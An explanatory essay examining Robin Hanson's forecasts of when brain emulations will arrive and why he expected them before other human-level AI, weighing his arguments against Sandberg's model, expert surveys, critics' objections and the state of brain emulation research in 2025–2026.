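# Robin Hanson's forecasts of when brain emulations will arrive

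## What Hanson claimed, from 1994 to The Age of Em

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making a machine with human-level intelligence by copying a particular human brain. Engineers would scan the brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that processes signals as those cells do. Nobody has yet done this for a human brain. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who earlier spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, has written about the idea since 1994. He first called such a copy an "upload" and later an "em", short for emulation. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society in which ems do nearly all the work.

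That description rests on a forecast that cheap ems will arrive within roughly a century and before human-level de novo AI, meaning AI that people design or train without copying a particular brain. Either the date or the order could be right while the other is wrong. For example, if de novo AI reached human level in 2040 and ems followed in 2090, Hanson would be right about the date but wrong about the order. He proposed the order first, as a supposition, and the date later.

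### Porting a mind

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay in the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*, explains emulation by comparing it to moving an old program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can work out what the program does and write a new one from scratch, or port it by translating the code piece by piece. Porting requires understanding the language of the code but not how the program achieves its results. Hanson likens designing an AI to rewriting the program, and uploading to porting it. He later gave the science journalist John Horgan a slightly different version, which appears in Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*. In that version, the programmer writes an emulator, software that makes the new computer look like the old one, so that the old program runs on it unchanged.

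In a brain, the behaviour of its small parts corresponds to the programming language. In 1994 Hanson allowed that these parts could be synapses, cells or clusters of cells, so long as each had limited internal states and limited ways of interacting with the rest. Researchers would first need a model of how each kind of part changes state in response to its interactions. They would then disassemble a real brain, identify every part, its state and its connections, and recreate the whole in a computer. If the models were good enough, the result should respond to inputs much as the original brain did, though nobody would know why it worked at any higher level. Hanson thought that adequate models must exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local and because brain states survive small disturbances, but he granted that the models might be hard to find. In a footnote he dismissed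 as "extremely unlikely" the physicist Roger Penrose's suggestion that non-local effects of quantum gravity play an important part in the brain.

Horgan asked why engineers should be able to emulate brains when scientists cannot explain them. Hanson answered that explanation comes in degrees. Engineers have built working substitutes for several organs that biologists only partly understand. Likewise, he argued, building an em requires understanding only how each type of cell processes signals.

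The book's definition of an em is behavioural. In Hanson's *Introduction* (2016) and the chapter after it, an em is adequate if it turns incoming signals into outgoing ones in nearly the way the scanned person did, so that one could talk with it and persuade it to do useful jobs. Hanson's claims about date and order don't depend on whether an em would feel anything. He had noted in 1994 that some people would doubt that the model had feelings, but that it would act as if it did.

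### The 1994 essay: an order without a date

*If Uploads Come First* gives neither a year for the arrival of uploads nor a number of decades until then. Its argument is conditional. Hanson reasoned that the brain is one of the most complex systems known, and that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest design tasks people ever confront. If so, economic growth and technical progress would probably produce computers as powerful as a brain well before anyone knew how to program them to think at a human level.

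Hanson argued that better hardware would not close the gap, because software improves separately. Programmers in 1994 could do far more with a thirty-year-old computer than its first users could. In a footnote, he allowed that the hardware of 1994 might already be enough for a slow AI with little need to deal with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer, but the program for it was missing. Uploads would come first if neuroscientists learned to model small brain units while the gap remained, even without understanding the brain's larger organisation.

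Hanson had little support for the premise that AI is hard, and he was open about it. In another footnote he called it "my impression from 9 years of A.I. research" and added that many AI researchers disagreed. He offered no measurement of progress in either field. He expected AI to be hard because the brain is complex and progress in understanding it is slow, but the same slowness could also delay the models of brain cells. Uploads come first only if knowledge of the brain's parts advances faster than knowledge of its design. The porting comparison shows that this could happen, since people do port programs they don't understand, but it gives no reason to think that it will happen soon or even that it is the more probable outcome. Hanson did describe the scenario as "rather likely", without giving a number.

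The nearest thing to a timetable is the advice at the end of the essay, addressed to readers who expected that they, or people they cared about, might live to see an upload transition. Because copying would drive wages down, Hanson advised them to shift their wealth from their ability to earn wages into mutual funds, real estate and the like, perhaps even by selling shares of their future wages. Those who couldn't diversify should save more. He suggested that anyone hoping to become one of the few heavily copied uploads consider how much they would value a hard and alien life, and that people planning to have their bodies frozen at death might want to leave explicit permission for uploading.

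All this is also conditional, since Hanson did not estimate how likely a reader in 1994 was to live that long. The financial advice did not depend on whether AI or uploads came first, because Hanson noted in another footnote that the same strategy suited a world in which AI came first.

### How a date entered

In July 2000 Hanson was still predicting the order in which technologies would arrive, without giving dates. He was arguing on an email list with Robert Bradbury, who preferred a gradual form of uploading that would need very advanced medical technology. In the thread *No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, Hanson (2000) thought it likely that someone would be able to make a single upload, for less than a billion dollars, "well before advanced nanotech". Bradbury guessed that a destructive brain scan might be feasible in ten or so years, and that another ten to fifteen might pass before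 running an upload cost less than feeding a person. Hanson confirmed that he had a destructive scan in mind but gave no years of his own. When Bradbury suggested that AI software might take over the economic roles of uploads before uploads existed, Hanson replied that "of course it is possible".

In June 2008, Hanson published *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers. He guessed that "our best chance of achieving" advanced machine intelligence "within a century" was to copy the brain instead of trying to understand the mind. This ranks the routes that might succeed within that time. It is not a forecast that ems will exist by 2108, because someone could agree with the ranking and still think that all the routes would probably fail.

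Hanson then gave reasons for optimism about the window. On current trends, he wrote, fast and cheap enough computers and brain scans would arrive "in a few decades", though models for every relevant type of neuron part might take longer. The same article gives 2075 as a possible time for the next jump in the economic growth rate, whatever the cause. Readers could take that year for a forecast of when ems will arrive, but it comes from a comparison of past eras of economic growth.

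*The Age of Em* (2016) is more direct. Hanson adopted the common guess that AI will bring the next great economic era, and in the opening chapter added his own guess that the first robots able to replace human workers wholesale will be ems, "within roughly a century or so". A few pages later he placed the em era "sometime in the next hundred years or so". According to the hardback jacket, ems will "probably be feasible" within about a hundred years. This is a weaker claim, because ems could be feasible long before they were cheap.

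Hanson used much the same figure in interviews about the book. He told Horgan that the three necessary technologies (computers, scans and models of brain cells) would probably be good enough within roughly a century. Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, reported that he expected ems "sometime in the next century". He also told Klein that the change would not come soon but could take as little as five years once it began, so he advised people to prepare rather than wait for clear signs.

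A revised paperback followed in June 2018, with four new sections and 18% more text. The summary booksellers used for it repeated the earlier forecast that ems will displace humans in most jobs once they can be made cheaply, "within perhaps a century". Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Hanson was a research associate, had quoted the same phrase from the book's website when it congratulated him on the book's publication.

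Counted literally from 2008, 2016 and 2018, a century gives three different deadlines, the last in 2118. The differences matter little because Hanson qualified the figure with "roughly", "perhaps" and "or so". He was giving an order of magnitude, which was too coarse to change with two or even ten years of news. Nobody can therefore refute the date claim in this century just by waiting, and progress in the underlying technologies can only make it look more or less plausible. His claim that ems will come before human-level de novo AI is much easier to refute, because the arrival of such AI in any year before ems would show it to be false.

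### What counts as arrival

Both claims need a definition of arrival, which Hanson gave in an exchange with the writer Calum Chace. Chace thought Hanson was assuming that the first ems would very quickly be perfect replicas of their originals, and expected a series of approximations instead. In his reply, *Chace on Age of Em* on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson agreed that imperfect emulations would come first, but said the em era "starts when ems are cheaper than humans for most jobs". To show how close a copy a useful em must be, he noted that a person on recreational drugs is a very good emulation of a normal human but is worth much less in most jobs.

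By this standard, a single convincing human emulation, run in a laboratory at enormous expense, would not fulfill the date claim. Cheap ems might follow soon after such a demonstration or much later. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson had imagined that the first machine would cost many billions of dollars, the first copy perhaps millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

Hanson's threshold was looser in 1994. He dated the "dawn" of the upload era from when people began investing in making uploads because the uploads could earn the money back, and he thought that even uploads with crude eyes and fingers might do so in trades such as writing novels or doing mathematics. The book's threshold, being cheaper than humans at most jobs, is much higher. It suits a book about an economy that runs on ems. It also applies the same standard to ems and AI when judging which comes first, since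 the kind of AI that Hanson expected to open a new era could also replace human workers wholesale. An AI that excels at only a few tasks doesn't meet that standard, nor does an em that is good only for research.

Chace also thought Hanson was dogmatic about the order of events, because he insisted that AI was making only modest advances and would produce little of interest before uploading arrived. Hanson answered that judging one of two events more likely to come first is no more dogmatic than judging the opposite. This fairly answers the charge of dogmatism by making the order a matter of probability, but it leaves open how large that probability is.

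### How much rests on the century

In an undated post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explained that he had estimated "within roughly a century" because people asked, and that the estimate "isn't central". His argument required that ems arrive before human-level AI built by the usual methods and before any other social disruption of similar size, even if ems take many centuries. He thought such AI would take centuries more at past rates of progress.

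The book's scenario requires more than ems arriving before de novo AI. If de novo AI followed within hours, as some of Hanson's readers expected, there would be no em era to describe. According to the chapter summaries on the book's website, de novo AI will be less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems arrive. That would allow an em era, which Hanson estimates might last only a year or two by the calendar but would seem like millennia to ems running at a thousand times human speed.

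When Horgan asked whether the book was a prediction or a thought experiment, Hanson replied that the future deserves a hundred books on different scenarios, so any scenario with at least a one percent chance merits its own, and that the em scenario meets that standard. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes him as expecting the book's analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition. The reviewer concluded that Hanson was not explicitly overconfident, but found such modest odds hard to reconcile with the book's level of detail, which includes two pages on how people of the far future might swear.

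These two figures are not enough to calculate a probability that ems come first. Dividing the second by the first gives a one-in-three chance that Hanson's assumptions hold, but only if the analysis is worthless whenever they fail. If it would still inform 5% of situations in that case, the same figures imply a chance of one in five. Both figures are also minimums, and the assumptions cover more than the order of arrival. Hanson assumed, for example, that ems would be hard to redesign and that markets would be competitive and lightly regulated.

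## Why Hanson expected ems within about a century

Hanson estimated roughly a century in two ways. He judged when three technologies would be good enough to make ems, and he extrapolated from the history of economic growth. Only the first method concerns ems in particular.

### Computers, scans and cell models

Running an em takes a great deal of computing. In a talk about the book, Hanson said ems would need computers that are cheap, fast and parallel (able to do many calculations at once). The book assumes that em hardware will probably be digital and specialised for emulation, and that the cost of running an em will rise roughly in proportion to its speed. Hanson was less sure how much computing a brain needs. As he was finishing the book, he told Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts that rough figures for the brain's memory and computing capacity would be helpful (Grace 2015,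 *Time flies when robots rule the earth*). By then he had been giving his estimate of a century for seven years, so it can't have depended much on those figures.

The scan must have enough spatial detail to trace which cells connect to which, and enough chemical detail to identify each cell's type. Hanson writes in his chapter summaries that the people who undergo the first, destructive scans will be at the peak of their careers.

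The last requirement is a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. In 2008 Hanson had already said that these models might take the longest to develop.

The book supports the date with Hanson's own judgement and some references. Its bibliography lists two works on the subject by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap he wrote with Nick Bostrom, describes the levels of detail at which engineers might simulate a brain and how much computing each would require. The other work is a forecasting model from 2014.

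### The record of economic growth

Hanson's other argument is based only on the history of economic growth. In his 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he modeled estimates of world output over two million years as a few eras of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 225,000 years under foraging and about every 900 years under farming, and it now doubles about every fifteen years. Growth therefore sped up roughly 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

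Hanson based the timing on how much the economy grew within each era. Foraging and farming each multiplied world output by a few hundred before a faster kind of growth took over. At fifteen years per doubling, output grows by a factor of 256 in eight doublings, or 120 years. If industry follows the same pattern, its era should end within about a century. The date depends on when one starts counting, because industrial growth built up gradually. Counting from 1900 puts the end in 2020, and counting from 1950 puts it in 2070.

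In May 2017, after a talk in which someone had apparently heard him forecast forty years, Hanson wrote that he had said only that past growth suggested another transition might come in roughly a century. He added that more data would be nice, but "we'd be fools not to look at the data we have".

Those data contain two transitions, and they can't show what will cause a third. De novo AI would fit the pattern as well as ems would, and so would some cause nobody has thought of. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson argued that it is hard to imagine another social disruption as big as AI, which makes AI of some kind the natural candidate. But the growth argument supports a date for ems only if his claim that ems will come before de novo AI is also true. *Forecasting transformative AI*, on the blog Cold Takes, uses the same kind of history to discuss advanced AI generally, and cites an extrapolation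 that implies explosive growth by 2043–2065.

### Sandberg's model

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to turn the technological judgement into probabilities. He simulated 100,000 possible futures, drawing the uncertain quantities at random. In each, emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all good enough.

To estimate when the hardware would be ready, Sandberg first sampled the level of detail that an emulation must capture, which determines how much computing it needs. He centred this on detailed electrophysiology, the electrical behaviour of individual cells, in line with the consensus at an earlier workshop. He then sampled a budget of between a million and a billion dollars, and a curve for the future price of computing that follows past prices but eventually levels off. For scanning, he assumed that serious work would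 start within the next thirty years and take about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. He assumed that work on the neuroscience would start at the same time, but gave its duration a standard deviation of thirty years. Sandberg doubted that anyone could estimate how long such an open-ended problem would take, because people learn which past projects it resembles only after making much of the progress.

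The paper's several versions give different results. When Hanson discussed it, he quoted a median of 2059, with quartiles of 2047 and 2074. Those figures come from versions 1.0 and 1.1, which used the economist William Nordhaus's data on computing. Version 1.2, the one in Hanson's bibliography, uses data from Koh and Magee and gives 2064, with the older results in an appendix. Every date is conditional on emulation ever being feasible.

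| Assumption about computing | Median arrival | Quartiles | Futures in which hardware is never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus data, levelling off (versions 1.0 and 1.1) | 2059 | 2047, 2074 | 51% |
| Koh and Magee data, levelling off (version 1.2) | 2064 | 2053, 2080 | 20% |
| Exponential improvement without limit (version 1.2, appendix) | 2115 | 2101, 2129 | None, given enough time |

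Hanson welcomed the model but objected to its assumption that the cost of computing would level off. In the version he read, costs came close to their minimum by about 2040, and in many futures emulation never became affordable. He could accept physical limits and slower progress, but he found it wildly implausible that costs would soon stop falling altogether while artificial devices were still far more expensive to run than brains, which are probably far from optimal. He also complained that the money available for a project never grew, as if economic growth had ended.

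Removing the floor, however, moves the median arrival date later, to 2115, because a pure exponential follows the slow long-run trend in computing and misses the faster progress after 2000. That median is 99 years after Hanson's book, and in nearly half of the simulated futures ems arrive more than a century after it. Budgets that grew with the economy would make the date earlier again, but Sandberg did not model them.

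Sandberg's arrival date marks the first emulation that a project could afford to run at human speed, for as much as a billion dollars, not the start of Hanson's em economy. Sandberg thought that emulations would begin to compete with human workers at roughly a million dollars each. In 56% of the futures in version 1.2, hardware arrives last, and cheap ems must then wait for prices to fall by up to another factor of a thousand. In the 35% in which neuroscience arrives last, computers have kept improving in the meantime, so ems could be cheap from the start. The model leaves out energy costs, even though in some futures a single emulation would use more electricity than the world now produces.

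Sandberg told readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt" because they largely combine his own guesses. Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) compared scenarios in *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century* and reached a similar date, judging it most likely that emulation would exist by 2063. One of their two greatest uncertainties was whether engineers could develop tiny probes to collect data from neurons in a living brain.

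### Alexander's objections

In his Slate Star Codex review, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander thought that Hanson held AI and brain emulation to different standards. Hanson set aside surveys of AI researchers, yet as far as Alexander could tell, he had not asked any neuroscientists when scanning and simulation might be ready. Alexander described the book's sources as enthusiastic futurists who had not talked to specialists either. That description is unfair to Sandberg, who drew on a workshop and on conversations with researchers developing the technology. But Sandberg asked the workshop what an emulation would require, and the dates in his model were his own.

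Alexander also argued that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. They built cars around combustion engines instead of artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' first plane did not flap its wings. This counts more against Hanson's claim about the order in which ems and other AI will arrive than against his date. It suggests that engineers will build intelligence another way first, but not that copying a brain will take more than a century.

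Alexander's evidence that brains are hard to copy bears directly on when ems might arrive. The nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, should be among the easiest animals to emulate, but Alexander called the history of attempts "a litany of failures". The team behind the leading project, OpenWorm, was reluctant to claim that its emulation behaved much like a real worm. A $1.3 billion effort to simulate a small part of a rat's brain had also failed, partly because of politics. Nobody knew how much small molecules or glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, affect how the brain works.

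Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that in the book he claims expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge social change. He called the likelihood of that scenario an auxiliary topic on which he claimed less expertise, and discussed whether an em civilisation would be good in the rest of the reply. This is a reasonable defence of the book, but it doesn't answer Alexander's three objections to the forecast.

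### The field in 2025 and 2026

Specialists have since given the estimates that Alexander found missing. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field with help from dozens of researchers in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) wrote that if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, the first human emulation might follow by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Schons called this optimistic and allowed for another 20 to 50 years, extending the range to the late 2090s.

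That whole range falls within Hanson's century. But Schons expects the first emulations to be generic brains built from many people's data, without any one person's memories or personality. Hanson's ems are valuable because they inherit the skills of the people scanned to make them, so Schons's milestone would come before the one Hanson needs.

Of the three requirements, scanning has advanced most clearly. A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. Researchers have about ten complete worm connectomes, and connectomes of a female fruit fly's brain and a male's whole central nervous system. They have imaged entire brains of larval zebrafish and are still correcting the reconstructions. In mice, the largest dense reconstruction covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues calculated that the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500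 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

Estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, have fallen even faster. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust put the imaging at $200–300 million and the human proofreading at $7–21 billion, and expected the work to take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks that about five years and $100 million could be enough, though elsewhere in the essay the estimate for the first map is "in the low hundreds of millions". The estimates have fallen mainly because proofreading is getting cheaper. Google's PATHFINDER software reduces the human work involved about 80-fold, and the research organisation E11 Bio is developing protein labels that make neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet, so the lower figures are still projections.

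Extrapolating to humans, Schons estimates that the first brain map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. An em economy could start from a few scans, because each can be copied any number of times. But Hanson expected wages to fall close to the cost of em hardware by the time engineers had scanned a thousand people, and at $10 billion each, those scans would cost $10 trillion.

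Chemical scanning is less advanced. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all the existing maps, show the shapes of cells but little about the molecules that govern how they respond. Most connectomes still lack molecular labels, though expansion microscopy can preserve them. This method swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its connections.

Computers can already run crude models at human scale. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated about five minutes of activity in 86 billion neurons, using 14,000 graphics processors and running at 1/120 of real speed. The researchers inferred the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many connections as a real one has.

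Computing still appears too expensive for ems to compete with human workers. A 2026 forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that running a human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, at up to five times human speed. The author relied heavily on the AI model Claude for such estimates, so they are rough. Even at the highest speed, the work a human does in an hour would cost $4,000 to $16,000. That price would have to fall at least a hundredfold to undercut a worker who costs $40 an hour.

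Cell models lag furthest behind. The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movement, but its connection strengths are fixed and it cannot learn. In 2024 a group at Berkeley used the complete wiring of a fly's brain to reproduce feeding, grooming and the fly's response to sugar. To do so, the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain, and the model does not fly or learn. MindStudio's *What Is Brain Emulation?* describes a later simulation by Eon Systems as an uploaded fly brain, but a structural map alone cannot show how each cell behaves. For mice, researchers have models only of brain regions, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. Carboncopies, an organisation that works towards emulation, acknowledges that nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

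Alexander's point about the worm therefore still holds, forty years after scientists published its first connectome. Schons offers the partial excuse that the worm is unusually hard to record. It twists and swings its head so much that researchers have recorded only about half of its neurons at once, and only by immobilising it.

A shortage of neural recordings holds back brain emulation in every species. A connectome shows which cells connect, but researchers need to observe living cells to learn how strongly and quickly they respond. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier to better models is a lack of experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult. They propose learning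 from small animals how a cell's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, and then applying those rules to larger brains, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

Learning is also hard to emulate, and an em that could not form new memories would be of little use in most jobs. Connections between neurons change over hours and days, but the methods that show them in enough detail destroy the tissue, so they capture only a single moment. The forum post calls the rules behind these changes "the critical uncertainty". Hanson was right in 2008 to suspect that cell models might take longest. Their arrival is also the hardest to predict, because the field has no standard test of how good an emulation is, whereas forecasts of scanning can extrapolate from its falling cost per neuron.

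Jain and Lichtman (2026), who study connectomes, expect AI to drive much of the further progress in mapping and simulating neural circuits. Schons expects smaller gains from AI overall, because better software cannot remove the time it takes to prepare and image tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that even superintelligent AI would need about a year or more to produce a human emulation, since it would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice and scan a brain. It also predicts human-level AI within twenty years and, without AI's help, emulation decades after that. If that is correct, ems could well arrive within Hanson's century, but after human-level AI.

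## Why Hanson expected other AI to take centuries

Hanson expected every other kind of human-level AI to take longer than ems, so ems could arrive late this century and still come first. In *The Age of Em* he wrote that, at the pace AI researchers had seen over the previous twenty years, half of AI's subfields would need two to four centuries to reach human-level abilities. He added that a broadly capable AI would take even longer, because it would probably need such abilities in most subfields. The two-to-four-century estimate is based on answers to a question Hanson asked AI researchers he happened to meet.

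### The question and the answers

In 2012 Hanson attended a conference on probability methods in AI, the part of AI he had known best when he worked in the field from 1985 to 1993. Afterwards, in *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that in twenty years this area had covered 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. The demonstration that impressed him most at the conference was a program that described simple videos in sentences. Human judges thought 26.7% of its sentences were true, which Hanson considered good for such a hard problem.

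A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed with his guess. Over the next five years Hanson put the question to about fifteen experts he met at workshops, talks and private events, and added their answers to the post. He asked them to judge their subfield as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier. Otherwise, he thought, they could look back and draw its boundaries around whatever had gone well. The rule guards against this, but it also keeps old dead ends in the sample and leaves out subfields that didn't exist yet.

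The answers varied widely. Melanie Mitchell said analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way, and Murray Shanahan gave 10% for knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts so a program can reason with them. Claire Cardie gave 20% for natural language processing. Aaron Dollar thought robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way. Boi Faltings, who worked on constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling), said programs had passed human level in it twenty years earlier. Experts on the same subject could also differ by a factor of two. Three years after Cardie gave her estimate, Henry Kautz put progress in language at 10%.

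### From percentages to centuries

Hanson turned these answers into a forecast by assuming that progress would continue at the same speed. A subfield that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years needs 400 years in total, so it has 380 left. One that covers 10% needs 200 years and has 180 left. The "two to four centuries" in the book is therefore the total time, including the 20 years already past.

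The estimate of centuries depends heavily on the assumption that progress continues at a constant speed. If the pace instead doubles every decade, and was already doing so during the twenty years that the expert looked back on, the subfield reaches human level after about 39 more years instead of 380. The 5% progress over those two decades would be followed by about 7%, 13%, 27% and 53% in the next four. If the doubling starts only after the first twenty years, reaching human level takes about 48 more years.

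| Subfield and expert | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at constant speed | Years left if the pace doubles every decade throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic grasping (Dollar, 2014) | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Over 62 |
| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 380 | 39 |
| Knowledge representation (Shanahan, 2012) | 10% | 180 | 30 |
| Natural language (Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 80 | 20 |
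| Constraint satisfaction (Faltings, 2013) | Already past human level | None | None |

If the pace of progress keeps doubling, the experts' disagreements about how far AI had come matter far less, and whether it was speeding up matters more. Hanson's experts did not agree on that either. Three saw steady progress, four saw acceleration, two saw a slowdown, and the other six gave no answer or may not have been asked. The timing of the answers suggests that any speed-up was recent. When AI Impacts first published a table of them, in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), only Dollar had reported acceleration. The other three reports of acceleration came in 2015 and 2016, and all three experts said it had begun within the previous two to five years.

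### Veterans and newcomers

In 2016 AI Impacts asked a larger group of machine learning researchers a similar question, about how far their area had come since they began working in it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares the two sets of answers. It extrapolates each answer at a constant speed, counts the years from 2020, and assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

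| Who answered | Number of people | Median years from 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

In February 2020 Hanson suggested to AI Impacts that one reason for the tenfold gap between the two surveys was that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. He proposed that the group filter its own sample in the same way. This filter raised the median from 36 years to 142. Experience seems to explain part of the gap, although eight people are too few to show how much.

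It is less clear why veterans give answers that imply later dates. Newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, in which case Hanson was right to leave them out. But if most progress came recently, a veteran's average includes many slow early years and understates the current pace. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their area was accelerating, which favours the second explanation.

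The choice of sample can change which arrives first, ems or de novo AI. Ems that arrive within a century of Hanson's book will come before human-level de novo AI if it arrives in 2162, but probably not if it arrives in 2056.

### Why Hanson distrusted forecasts and demonstrations

Hanson knew that AI researchers who are asked for a date usually say 40 or 50 years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he said he didn't believe them because people thinking about something distant and abstract tend to trust simple theories and neglect messy details. For example, someone may be confident of having a happy marriage one day but unsure whether their current relationship will last the week. Likewise, Hanson argued, a researcher who has struggled with one set of problems for twenty years knows which obstacles remain, but forgets them when asked about AI in general.

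He cited inconsistent survey answers as evidence. Researchers gave much later dates for people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do nearly everything, though such computers should soon lead to job losses. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, the median answer to the main question in the 2016 survey was 40 years, while another wording produced an estimate of 122 years. This inconsistency is a good reason to doubt direct forecasts, but it doesn't show that the earlier dates are the wrong ones. Asking respondents about past progress didn't produce later dates overall either. Extrapolating their answers gives 2056, the same year as the median direct forecast.

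Hanson was equally wary of impressive demonstrations. He told AI Impacts that AI had boomed in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, and that each time people pointed to machines doing things no machine had done before. In the 1960s, some thought a program able to play chess could do anything. He accepted that AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, was a larger jump than steady progress would produce. But he thought computing had seen comparable jumps throughout the previous seventy years, and that experienced researchers could list the simplifications that had made Go easier than most real tasks.

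He had made a related argument in *This Time Isn't Different*. The columnist David Brooks had written that cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data set the current boom apart, and Hanson replied that most earlier booms had those too. He also explained how machines could improve greatly without displacing many workers. If the abilities needed to take over human jobs are spread evenly across twenty powers of ten, a tenfold improvement in machines would displace only 5% of workers.

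These arguments support extrapolation only while AI research keeps working in much the same way. Hanson said so in the interview: "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant."

### Objections to the estimate

Alexander objected on Slate Star Codex that the surveys Hanson set aside had used validated methods to question hundreds of researchers, whereas Hanson relied on what he called "meeting experienced AI experts informally". Peter McCluskey, who writes Bayesian Investor, was more sympathetic in *AGI Timelines* (2016). He thought Hanson had good reason to want an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar past cases, because forecasters often go wrong by ignoring it. But the forecasting experts he consulted recommended balancing it against the details of the present case, and Hanson had used only one method to make a numerical estimate of when AI would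 arrive.

Alexander also expected AI progress to speed up, because the future will have a bigger economy, better supporting technology and more money for AI research. Hanson had argued in the book that extra funding usually brings less than proportionate progress. Alexander looked up the study cited for this and found that it concerned how government spending on agricultural research affects crop productivity. He thought it was weak evidence for a claim about AI, especially since private research spending often has much larger effects.

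McCluskey pointed out that Alexander had missed a second study, cited by Hanson elsewhere in the book, that covers all research spending in 30 countries. This study makes Hanson's claim about funding more credible, but the claim is too weak to rule out acceleration. For example, if the pace of research rises only with the square root of funding, it will still double every decade if funding quadruples every decade.

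McCluskey objected to Hanson's use of the median subfield. If subfields are tasks that an AI must master, such as vision and language, the median is a sensible guide, and the slowest subfields may matter even more. But if they are rival strategies for producing intelligence, one success can make the rest obsolete, as neural networks were already doing to genetic algorithms. Hanson's list includes both. Robotic grasping is a task, while knowledge representation is closer to a strategy, and an AI might reach human level without anyone finishing what researchers in that subfield had in mind in 1992. McCluskey gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about when de novo AI would arrive, given Hanson's assumptions about ems.

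Another objection concerns the computing power that the forecast implies. Researchers made the progress that Hanson's experts reported while their computing power was growing nearly a thousandfold every twenty years, so extending that progress for 372 years means extending that growth too. If the price of computing keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years and the world economy keeps growing by 3.5% a year, the largest training run in 2392 will use about 10^53 times as much computing as the largest in 2020. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, so the 2392 run would take about 10^76 operations.

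That is far more than evolution needed to produce human brains, and more than all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth could power on ordinary computers. Physical limits would stop the trend long before then. The calculation is a reductio ad absurdum. Evolution produced intelligence with much less and without a designer, so AI should not need nearly as much. A more plausible reading of the experts' answers is that the percentages will rise faster as the inputs multiply. Similarly, a dollar invested at 10% a year takes 217 years to reach $1 billion, a tenth of $10 billion, but only 24 more years to reach the full $10 billion.

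Hanson could repeat his 1994 argument that software, not hardware, holds AI back. But this answer fits badly with his suggestion in the book that better algorithms depend on better hardware. The objection is also weaker against a shorter forecast. Extrapolating for the 142 years implied by the veterans in the 2016 survey gives about 10^43 operations, which is still enormous but harder to dismiss.

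In a 2022 comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a post by Jotto999 (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano checked some of the survey's answers against what had happened since. He gave a then-current OpenAI model ten letter-string puzzles of the kind Mitchell had used to study analogy, and it got nine right. He thought language processing had advanced by much more than another 20% since Cardie's answer, because it was becoming hard to name a language task at which models were worse than people. He was less sure about robotic grasping, but doubted that it had progressed by less than 10% over the previous decade. Dollar had put its progress over twenty years at under 1%.

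These judgements come from one critic, Christiano, who already thought Hanson's estimates were unreasonable. He predicted that experts would now give much higher percentages in answer to the same question, but he did not ask them. The Mitchell example is still a fair test by Hanson's own rule, because it uses the subfield's old problems instead of new ones chosen to make AI look good.

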